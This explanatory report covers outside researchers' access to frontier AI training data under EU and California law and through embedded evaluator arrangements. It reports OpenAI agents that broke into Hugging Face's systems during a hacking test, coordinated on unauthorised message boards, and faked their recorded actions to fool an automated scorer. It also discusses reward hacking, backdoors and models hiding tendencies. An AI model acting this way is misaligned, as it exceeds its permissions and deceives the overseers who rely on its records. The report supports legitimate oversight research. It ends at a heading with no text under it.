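Open corpora resemble frontier pretraining data far more than they resemble frontier post-training data. Olmo 3 and most frontier models draw on much of the same web text, even if their developers filter it differently. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data mainly covers mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. Frontier developers train agents on large private collections of tasks, which may have no open equivalent.

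Rollouts are even harder to replace, because each one records what a particular model did at a particular point in its training. Researchers could use Olmo's rollouts to learn how reward hacking develops in Olmo, but not to find out whether GPT-6 Astra was rewarded for cheating.

The case for access is therefore stronger for post-training data than for pretraining data. It also involves less data, though developers may not be more willing to share it. Apollo points out that bulk training text is valuable only in large quantities, so a developer can protect it by limiting how much leaves its machines. But the design of a reward signal or the source of a set of tasks might fit in a few sentences, which an inspector would remember after leaving.

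To limit that risk, Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. The outsider could also write instructions for an AI grader, which the developer would run on the private data before returning the scores. Apollo relies on voluntary cooperation for all of this. It accepts that regulation could make the assessments mandatory, but does not expect that to happen in time.

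The table lists research questions and the least access that could be enough to answer each one. None of the questions about a frontier model requires a copy of its training data.

| Research question | Least access that could answer it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How does a certain kind of data change a model's behaviour? | An open-corpus model and enough computing to retrain it | Whether the effect is as strong in a frontier model |
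| Can the model recite a text that the researcher already has? | Ordinary queries | Whether a model that fails to recite it has still memorized it |
| How much of its corpus has the model memorized? | Tests that the developer runs on a random sample, chosen by the researcher's rule | Whether the sample came from the whole corpus |
| Does the model behave better when it suspects a test? | Its raw reasoning, with permission to edit it, and its internal activity | Whether the methods catch all unspoken awareness |
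| Does the model still have knowledge that the developer says it filtered out? | Permission to fine-tune the model | Whether the model worked the knowledge out from other material |
| Did a filter miss dangerous documents? | Searches and classifiers that the developer runs on the corpus, including rejected data | Whether the search covered everything, and what the classifier missed |
| Where did a known backdoor trigger come from? | A search that the developer runs, with the sources and dates of the matches | Whether the backdoor also has triggers that never appear in the data |
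| Which training examples caused a behaviour? | Influence scores and a short retraining test that the developer runs, using its data, weights and checkpoints | Whether the result holds for the full training run |
| Did a dangerous tendency appear during training and then fade from view? | Tests on intermediate checkpoints, which the developer could run | Whether the tendency disappeared or the model learned to hide it |
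| Did training reward the model for cheating or scheming? | Inspection of rollouts and reward signals | Whether inspectors would recognise subtle cases |
| Did the developer train away the warning signs? | The developer's log of changes during training, with supporting records | Whether the log is complete |
| Did the developer plant a secret loyalty? | Inspection of the post-training data | Whether the developer showed all of it |

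## What do laws and companies let outsiders see today?

Answering most of those questions requires something from inside the company, such as a search of the corpus that the developer runs or a look at its rollouts. The main laws now in force in the EU and California give independent safety researchers no right to either. Both require developers to publish some facts about their data, and EU officials can demand more. OpenAI and Anthropic have also invited a few outsiders to work in their offices, but kept the right to remove material from what those outsiders publish.

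### What the EU AI Act gives the public and the regulator

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on the European Commission's form. Developers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. The form covers every stage of training. Developers name the large public datasets they used, list the web domains that supplied the most content, and say whether they trained on licensed archives, users' data or synthetic data. They also describe how they handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. The form has no field for reward signals or rollouts.

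The list of domains is probably the most useful part for safety research, but it covers only the top 10% by amount of content, and less for small companies. A researcher who suspects that someone planted poisoned text on an obscure forum can't rule out that the developer crawled the forum just because it isn't listed. Even if the forum is listed, the researcher can't tell which of its pages survived filtering.

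Small developers have had little trouble with the form. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a Mozilla-supported study in which researchers graded five of the first summaries. Four passed, including Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, which got straight A's. Microsoft's Phi failed. In March 2026, seven months after the duty to publish summaries took effect, the researchers could find none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They suspected that the companies were taking advantage of the period before the Commission could enforce the duty.

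The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. At that point, the AI Accountability Lab, where two of the three researchers work, had 39 summaries to assess and counted 20 still missing. OpenAI and Google now publish summaries. The timing suggests that the threat of a fine led more developers to publish than the duty alone had, although many still hadn't complied when enforcement began.

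The Act also makes developers keep a longer technical file, which they must give on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The file must describe where the data came from, how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered it, and how the developer checked for unsuitable sources and bias. This would be useful to anyone checking a biosecurity filter, but developers only have to give the file to officials, and the Act's confidentiality rules protect it.

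The Commission may demand any information beyond the file that it needs to check that a developer is complying, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model. The article on evaluations mentions access through an API, other technical means and source code, but not training data. A demand for information could presumably cover some of that data.

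The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, and its scientific panel can warn it about a risk or ask it to request information from a developer. These experts would work on the Commission's behalf and under its confidentiality rules. A university group that wanted to know whether preference data had weakened the safeguards in GPT-6 Astra would have no way to apply for access to that data, whereas the Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a procedure for requesting platform data.

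### California's disclosure laws

California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data since January 2026. The law lists 12 topics, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Developers must name the sources or owners of their datasets, describe the kinds of data in them, give a rough number of data points and explain what the data does for the system. They must also say:

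- whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether it includes protected works or personal information
- when they collected it, and whether they are still collecting
- whether they cleaned or processed it, and why
- whether they used synthetic data.

The law covers systems released since 2022, applies to companies of any size and makes no general exception for open-weight models. It exempts some systems used for security, aviation and defence. It sets no penalties, so the state would probably have to enforce it through California's unfair competition law.

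Developers have published very broad descriptions of their training data. OpenAI wrote one disclosure for all its systems, using categories such as public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Researchers can't use it to find out what changed between two models, which is often the first thing to check when a new model behaves worse than the old one. OpenAI says it began collecting data in about 2018, but its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra lists web data going back to 2013. The two dates probably measure different things, but outsiders have to guess. xAI published similarly broad categories and is challenging the law in court.

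SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, leaves out training data altogether. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. A developer must also say how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it doesn't have to involve any. (Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.)

### What a list of contents leaves out

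More detailed summaries might help less than their supporters hope. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that knowing what a dataset contains reveals little about why the developer included it, or how anyone could object. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own web crawlers, and outsiders don't know how those crawlers find and prioritise pages. Earlier research on crawlers found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites that belong to institutions.

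For example, a summary of Olmo 3's training data that named Common Crawl as the source would look the same whichever pages the developers had chosen to repeat or drop.

Orr also objects that developers write their documentation after they have built the dataset. They improvise a lot while building it, but the documentation describes a tidy sequence of steps that seem to have involved no choices. If Orr is right, even the technical file for the AI Office could mislead its readers. Records made at the time, such as a log of each change to the data and the reason for it, would be harder to tidy up.

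Orr focuses mainly on people whose work or interests a dataset affects, but the argument also applies to safety research. It suggests that a right to inspect the corpus would not always be enough, because a researcher could read every document and still not know why a developer had relaxed a filter. The contents are enough for other purposes, such as the audit of LAION-5B.

### What counts as "appropriate" access for evaluators

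The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring companies to share training data with outsiders. The Code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. According to a comparison of company practices by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort. They must give evaluators adequate access, time, resources and information, including "relevant training data".

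That phrase could cover a great deal or almost nothing. The Code's standard is what is "appropriate", which it defines by best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" processes. To make this concrete, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three amounts of information about training data that a developer could disclose. "Dual-use" material here means knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as some virology.

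| Disclosure | What the evaluator learns about the training data |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Topics and sources the developer excluded, dual-use topics it included, subjects covered in fine-tuning and safety training, and the document setting out how the model should behave |
| Substantial | The share of dual-use material, an estimate of how much got past the filters, and how common it is in each language and medium |
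| Comprehensive | The full composition in figures, how the developer selected and filtered real data and made synthetic data, and controlled queries of the datasets |

Even comprehensive disclosure gives outsiders much less than a copy of the training data. It allows controlled queries, which are similar to the developer-run searches that would answer many questions about memorization and poisoning. The disclosures in the "substantial" row would help outsiders check a filter, but they would have to rely on the developer's own estimate.

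Charnock and colleagues then combine these amounts with kinds of access to the model, and match the resulting levels to the Code's three standards. Level 1, for the best practice standard, lets evaluators query the model, including versions without safety training, and gives them minimal information about training data. Level 2, for the state of the art standard, adds fine-tuning and the probabilities behind the model's outputs. Level 3, for the "more innovative" standard, adds the model's internals and a detailed breakdown of its datasets.

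Level 2 adds nothing on training data, though Charnock and colleagues believe developers could safely disclose more. They kept Level 2 at the minimal amount because no frontier company appeared to have gone further. This makes the standard somewhat circular, since the leading companies set the state of the art and can keep it low by all refusing to share. The levels are also based on public information, and some companies may have shared more in private.

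The Future of Life Institute's comparison, which covers models from 2025, describes evaluators' access to models, but none of the entries mentions training data. OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints of GPT-5 and a version without its safety training. Google let them test Gemini 2.5 Pro with the filters off.

Time also limits what outside evaluators can learn. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. xAI reported giving evaluators more than five weeks. An evaluator with a week to test a model would struggle to use a detailed account of its training data, let alone design queries to run on the data.

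The Code was also not written for independent researchers. The developer picks the evaluators, who assess the risks the Code covers and accept strict confidentiality rules. This makes them closer to third-party auditors than to independent researchers, even when they come from universities.

### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

Some developers have let outsiders see far more than any law requires. The best example is probably *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI let two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work at its offices for six days.

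The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 full transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. The original plan was for a two-day visit, but when the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a more complete set. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

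With this generous access, the investigators produced findings that were unflattering to OpenAI. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack, and at least 20% of those in the dataset had shown a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the investigators' analysis is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own account.

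But OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions in advance, and none covered how the behaviour arose in training. METR had listed that topic in an earlier post about how to investigate such incidents. The agreed scope also left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI had already said publicly that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so the investigators knew of evidence outside that scope. METR describes the scope as agreed, so OpenAI may not have flatly refused to include these topics.

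The investigators found that the agents worked hard to fake their recorded actions because they believed an automated scorer would check them. Yet the agents made no effort to disguise their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. METR isn't sure why. One of its guesses is that reinforcement learning had taught the agents not to worry about scorers reading their thoughts. Rollouts and reward signals from training could have helped check that guess, but the investigators had only transcripts of the agents taking the test.

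MINT Research reports that Michael Chen, an AI science adviser to California's emergency services office, called for an outside "deep dive" into the training findings after the reports came out. That would be a much bigger job than reviewing the test, because a full training run would produce many more transcripts. The test transcripts were already too long for three people to read in six days, so they handed much of the work to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable".

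OpenAI also influenced what the investigators published. It could remove any non-public information, and it allowed them to quote no more than thirty passages of raw reasoning, although their private report contained over 100. METR says OpenAI cut nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the text says so. METR also accepted some of OpenAI's suggestions on structure, emphasis and tone.

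METR writes that it was conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also says that METR needs good relationships with the companies and designed the project partly to protect those relationships, for instance by offering participants a "silent exit option". An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

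### Who decides what evaluators can publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a more permanent arrangement. In an essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he committed the company to giving embedded evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. If Anthropic keeps this promise, outsiders could examine the stages of training that the OpenAI investigation left out.

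Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's team had started. The company said it wasn't publishing the information itself because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Instead, evaluators would see the information and publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. Anthropic also said evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), while Anthropic kept the power to require redactions.

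Redactions were already in dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working inside one company might carry information to a rival. Ideas under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators work and banning evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

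The companies dispute parts of this account, and *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises their replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. Reuters' two sources said that both companies had sought strict control until at least 5 October, and one said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

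Trade secrets are a reasonable concern, since a leak to a rival could do real damage. But as another of Reuters' sources pointed out, what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what outsiders need to judge a risk. This is especially likely with post-training data. If a badly designed reward signal led a model to cheat, an evaluator could hardly explain the problem without describing the signal.

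METR tested the promises in its first big publication from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked from about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

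METR could state its main conclusions freely, so Anthropic arguably kept its promise about key findings. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could still disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite unsure about it. Other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently, but they can't examine it.

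Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, some of them have, by METR's own account, close social ties to people at AI companies, and it has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. The point about authority is hard to answer, but the charge that METR isn't independent looks weaker after November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by then, which Anthropic's own report had not concluded. Evaluators can evidently disagree with a company in public, though they still depend on it for the next set of documents.

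### Has voluntary access produced research on a frontier corpus?

There is no known public example of outsiders searching, sampling or reading a frontier model's pretraining corpus and publishing what they learned, or of outsiders systematically studying its post-training data. Three cases come close. METR's team at OpenAI read raw transcripts, but these came from a test rather than from the training data. METR's team at Anthropic saw a lot of internal data, but the published work was about the speed of research. Anthropic's auditing game gave some teams the training data, but for a model in which Anthropic had planted an objective.

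Developers publish some results of their own checks. According to MINT Research, Anthropic said that it had screened Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning tasks before training, and that the screening "did not catch every problematic environment" in time. This admission is candid and useful, but it would be more useful if an outsider could look at the tasks that got through and see what the model had learned from them.

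The lack of examples is weaker evidence of refusal than it may seem, because embedded evaluation is only a few months old and METR didn't need the corpus to estimate how fast Anthropic's research was moving. Some unpublished work may also be under way. The OpenAI investigation is stronger evidence, because the training records bore directly on an obvious question and the agreed terms left that question out.

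On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Goodfire previously traced a change in Olmo's safety behaviour to particular preference examples, using data that anyone can download. If OpenAI let Goodfire do the same with OpenAI's preference data and publish the results, that would show that voluntary access can support this kind of research.

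## Has mandated researcher access to platform data worked?

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, is probably the closest thing in current law to a right of access to training data. A public authority decides which researchers may see a platform's internal data, and the platform must then provide it. OpenAI, by contrast, chose Goodfire, METR and its other assessors itself and negotiated with them over what they could see. Researchers have been able to apply for access under Article 40 since October 2025, but by mid-September 2026 the authorities had approved no applications.

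### How Article 40 works

Article 40 covers services that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. There were 28 at the end of August, according to Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026).

Paragraph 12 of the article covers data that anyone can already see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company and can then collect this data in bulk. Paragraph 4 covers data that the company does not publish, such as users' recommendation histories or the results of internal experiments. To get this data, researchers first need approval from a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Anyone who wanted training data would have to use paragraph 4.

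Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the text of the article, which has seven conditions for applicants under paragraph 4. They must:

- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who is funding the research
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential
- show that they need the data, for the period requested, and that the request is proportionate
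- use it to study systemic risks in the EU, or measures against those risks
- commit to publishing their results free of charge.

Paragraph 12 drops the requirements to belong to a research organisation and to publish, so campaign groups and unaffiliated researchers can use it too. EU privacy law applies to both routes, and the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) discuss how it interacts with the DSA.

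The Act explains "systemic risk" mostly by example. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) lists four groups of risks: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights such as privacy and free expression; harm to elections, civic debate and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children, or people's physical and mental well-being. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) describes this list as a minimum that could grow. Under Article 34 of the Act (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022), the risk can come from how people use a service, or from the design or functioning of the service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems".

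The procedure for non-public data is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the coordinator in their own country or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base. Only the coordinator in the company's country can decide. For most large platforms, that is the Irish media regulator.
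2. Within 80 working days, the coordinator either sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data or tells the researcher why it won't. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
3. The reasoned request sets the date and the form of access. The company might send the researchers a copy, or let them work on the data in a secure computing environment without taking it away. The coordinator publishes a summary of the request.
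4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds. Either it doesn't have the data, or sharing the data would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. The coordinator rules on this within another 15 days.
5. A company that still objects has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. Mediation must start within 20 working days of that request and can last another 40. The coordinator can decline to take part, and its decision stands if the talks fail. Both sides can go to court at any point.

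A case that used up every deadline would take nearly eight months, not counting extensions or court cases.

On paper, researchers are in a stronger position than METR was at OpenAI or Anthropic. The company can't choose the question, and Article 40 doesn't give it a right to approve the results, although the coordinator may consider a non-disclosure agreement when setting the conditions for access. Under the preamble to the delegated act, commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get the data, not an automatic reason to refuse it. The company must also supply the documentation researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks and change logs. The maximum fine for breaking the Act's rules is 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

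### More than ten months without an approval

The EU adopted the Act in October 2022, and researchers expected to be able to start requesting non-public data on 17 February 2024. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, applied that day for data about the use of chatbots before the European Parliament elections in June. But the Commission had not finished the delegated act, and the procedure did not open until late October 2025, more than a year after the elections.

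The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for social media data, and their subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features. A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access but that regulators were getting closer to granting it (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In June, the law firm Matheson wrote that the Irish regulator had still not sent any company a reasoned request.

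The latest report is from 16 September, when Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS gave a conference talk on Article 40. According to Bruns's (2026) notes on the talk, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, the coordinators had approved no applications for non-public data and were going through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval.

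One published account seems to contradict this. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (4 September 2026) that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. AlgorithmWatch's own page, *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, describes only a request, which the group sent to the German coordinator in the first week of the new rules. The group wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the summary. The page dates from that week, so approval could have come later. But Weller's talk came 12 days after Vermeulen and Lemoine's article, so AlgorithmWatch had almost certainly requested the data but not obtained it.

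### The rejected request for TikTok data

*If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, describes their team's failed application for data access. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which hidden influencer marketing and political livestreams on TikTok seemed to have given some candidates an unfair boost. The subject fitted the Act well, since the Commission had already opened an investigation into TikTok and election risks.

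The team asked for public posts with certain hashtags and from certain accounts, which were hard to collect with TikTok's research tools. They also asked for non-public data: records of posts people had reshared outside TikTok, content users had reported, and the company's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

They applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later, because it failed five of the seven conditions:

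- The team had not proved their affiliation, because they sent documents in the wrong language. The Irish regulator accepts only English and Irish, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.
- They had not said enough about their independence from commercial interests.
- They had not shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
- They had not justified the data and the time frames well enough.
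- They had not explained clearly enough what they could publish without breaching data protection rules.

The Irish regulator rejected the team's application in February 2026, although two of the team had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on putting Article 40 into practice and their plans for handling the data followed standards that had satisfied research funders. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that an application is a legal procedure, in this case under Irish law, and that a university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff need to be involved from the start. They also think they applied too soon, as the regulator published its guidance in the same month it rejected them.

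The regulator never sent TikTok a request, so the company had no part in the decision and no need to raise trade secrets or security. Removing a company's veto is therefore not enough to get data to researchers. Somebody still has to vet the applicants, and a process strict enough to protect sensitive data can also keep out competent people who haven't learned how to fill in the forms. More applicants will presumably succeed as guidance improves, but they will still need lawyers and security specialists, which small research groups may not have.

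Applicants also have to describe precisely the data they want without having seen it. Seiling and colleagues point out that outsiders don't know what data the platforms collect. Companies are meant to help by publishing catalogues of their data, though researchers can also request data that isn't listed. Weller called the catalogues published so far underdeveloped and highly superficial.

### The fine on X

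The Commission has done more to enforce access to public data. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million under the Act. About €40 million was for obstructing researchers' access to public data under paragraph 12 (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

For the first five months after the duty took effect in 2023, X had no defined process for assessing applications and did not grant any. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It told the Commission about only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time. X often asked for more information on one point and then rejected the applicant on another. It turned away researchers from outside the EU, although the law has no such restriction. It also prohibited researchers from scraping (using software to collect public pages). The access it granted was no better than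 what anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

The Commission's decision will help other researchers too. It establishes that they don't have to pay, belong to an institution or live in the EU to get public data, and that a platform can't use its contract terms to ban eligible researchers from scraping. The Commission also interprets systemic risk broadly, so a study of elections around the world, for example, can qualify if it helps people understand threats to elections in the EU.

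Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch and Seiling coordinates a project that monitors Article 40, so both have an interest in strong enforcement. But their facts come from the Commission's decision, which draws on X's internal documents.

The fine came more than two years after the duty took effect, a long wait for data on a fast-moving subject. The Commission has also accepted binding commitments from AliExpress, and in October 2025 it issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over access to public data. Because there are no vetted researchers yet, it has had no opportunity to punish anyone for withholding non-public data from them.

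### Could a researcher request ChatGPT's training data?

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because it answers users' queries, including by searching the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vetted researchers will then be able to request non-public data from a frontier AI developer. Neither Article 40 nor the delegated act mentions training data. Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither defines "data".

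Several parts of the law support a researcher's request for training data. The preamble to the delegated act says that the range of data researchers can request may evolve, and its examples include test results for new features and data on content moderation systems, such as logs of changes to them. Preference data that trains ChatGPT to decline harmful requests serves a similar purpose to a content filter. The Act also covers risks from the design of a service and its related systems, and the choice of training data is arguably part of a model's design. In discussing OpenAI's duty to assess risks, Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that everything from training data to the ranking of results affects the information ChatGPT gives people, but they don't claim that researchers have a right to the training data.

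OpenAI would have good arguments too. The examples in the preamble all come from running a service: users' profiles, comments, advertising, moderation and prices. None comes from building a model. Article 40 also has a separate paragraph under which companies must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms, but only to regulators. OpenAI could argue that lawmakers meant to keep such details between companies and officials. (The researcher could reply that an explanation isn't the same thing as data, and that paragraph 4 has no exception for algorithms.)

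It is also unclear which parts of ChatGPT the designation covers. Many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search, and the Commission calls the service a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system", but leave the question open. If search and chat use the same underlying model, it would be hard to say that the model's training data belongs to only one of them.

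A request for the whole corpus would almost certainly fail under any definition of "data", because the researcher would have to show that they needed all of it. They would also have to explain why they couldn't use another source for material such as public web pages, which they can get from Common Crawl.

### What counts as data?

The platforms have been arguing for narrow definitions since before the procedure opened. Annabell studied ten submissions to the Commission's 2024 consultation, covering 15 of the 25 services then designated. Amazon and Booking.com argued that "data" should mean only raw quantitative datasets. X objected to giving researchers raw data. Meta said companies shouldn't have to create new data for researchers.

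For training data, Meta's argument could matter most. Much of the research that outsiders could do without a copy of the corpus depends on results the developer would have to produce, such as search results and memorization rates. If companies don't have to create anything new, researchers can't demand these results.

A secure environment might solve part of the problem. The researcher could search the existing corpus there, and the delegated act requires the environment's operator to provide enough computing power for the project. But data attribution also needs the model's weights and sometimes its checkpoints. Whether those count as "data" is another unsettled question.

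A narrow request would have the best chance. Suppose a researcher suspects that preference data has taught ChatGPT to go along with users who talk about harming themselves. The Act lists harm to mental well-being among its risks. The researcher could ask for one model version's preference examples on that subject and the instructions given to raters, and offer to read everything on OpenAI's own machines. OpenAI could object that this would reveal trade secrets. The coordinator would then have to consider how likely and serious the harm from disclosure would be, and how far the conditions of access would reduce it. The researcher might get only a sample or a detailed summary, but even that would reveal more than OpenAI's public disclosures do.

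Other safety questions fit the Act less well. Hazardous biology in the training data could count as a risk to public security or public health, and memorized addresses as a risk to privacy. Researchers would find it much harder to argue that cheating during a training run is a risk of ChatGPT, at least before OpenAI releases the model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test, so researchers might be unable to get their training records for the same reason.

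The Act also leaves out most frontier developers' chatbots. Anthropic's Claude was not among the designated services when Peers last updated his summary in October. Google Search is designated, so a researcher could try the same arguments to seek data on the model that writes AI Overviews.

The first request for training data would probably end up in court. Matheson says that a company that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may need to challenge the coordinator's request in Ireland soon after receiving it. Amazon and Zalando have already challenged their designations under the Act, lost in the EU's General Court and appealed. Peers says the courts have not yet decided whether private parties can enforce the Act, so a researcher whom OpenAI refused might have to wait for the Commission to enforce it.

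### What would carry over to training data?

A law on training data could copy much of Article 40's procedure, which already deals with several problems that arose when OpenAI and Anthropic invited outsiders in. A public authority would approve the project, the company would have to offer an alternative if it objected, and anyone could read a summary of what researchers had requested.

A law on training data would need to define "data" much more precisely and specify whether developers must run searches and tests on request. Otherwise, developers could repeat the arguments that Meta and Amazon made about platform data. A useful catalogue would also matter more, because TikTok users have at least some idea of what it stores, while few outsiders have seen how a frontier developer organises its reinforcement-learning tasks.

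Under Article 40, a company can object that it doesn't have the requested data, which the delegated act lists as an example of a valid reason. This matters less for platforms than for AI developers, because platforms need their posts, accounts and advertising records to run their businesses. Without a duty to keep records, the same rule would let a developer delete its rollouts and then truthfully say it had nothing to share.

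Delay would also do more damage to research on training data than to research on platforms. A study of the 2024 Romanian election is still useful in 2027, but OpenAI's training-data summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra came out only nine months apart. If an application took the full eight months, the researcher might have just started reading the data when OpenAI replaced the model. The findings could still improve later models, but they would come too late to affect the release of the model studied.

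Article 40's provision on public data has achieved the most, but it has no real equivalent for training data. When X obstructed researchers, they already knew roughly what they were missing because the posts were public, and some could scrape them anyway. This helped them document their complaints, and the Commission interviewed or corresponded with more than 20 researchers and experts for its case. Researchers can collect ChatGPT's answers, but they can't scrape its private training data, so they would find it much harder to tell whether OpenAI had given them an incomplete dataset. The regulator would need its own way to check that the data was complete, and staff who understand how developers train models.

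## What does clinical-trial data sharing show?

By mid-September 2026, regulators had not approved any request for platforms' internal data under the Digital Services Act. Medicine has a much longer record of outside access to company data. Drug companies pay for many of the trials used to decide whether their products reach patients, and since about 2010 outside researchers have obtained some of the detailed records from those trials. In two well-known cases, they concluded that a drug was less useful or more dangerous than the published papers had suggested.

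### What companies have to disclose

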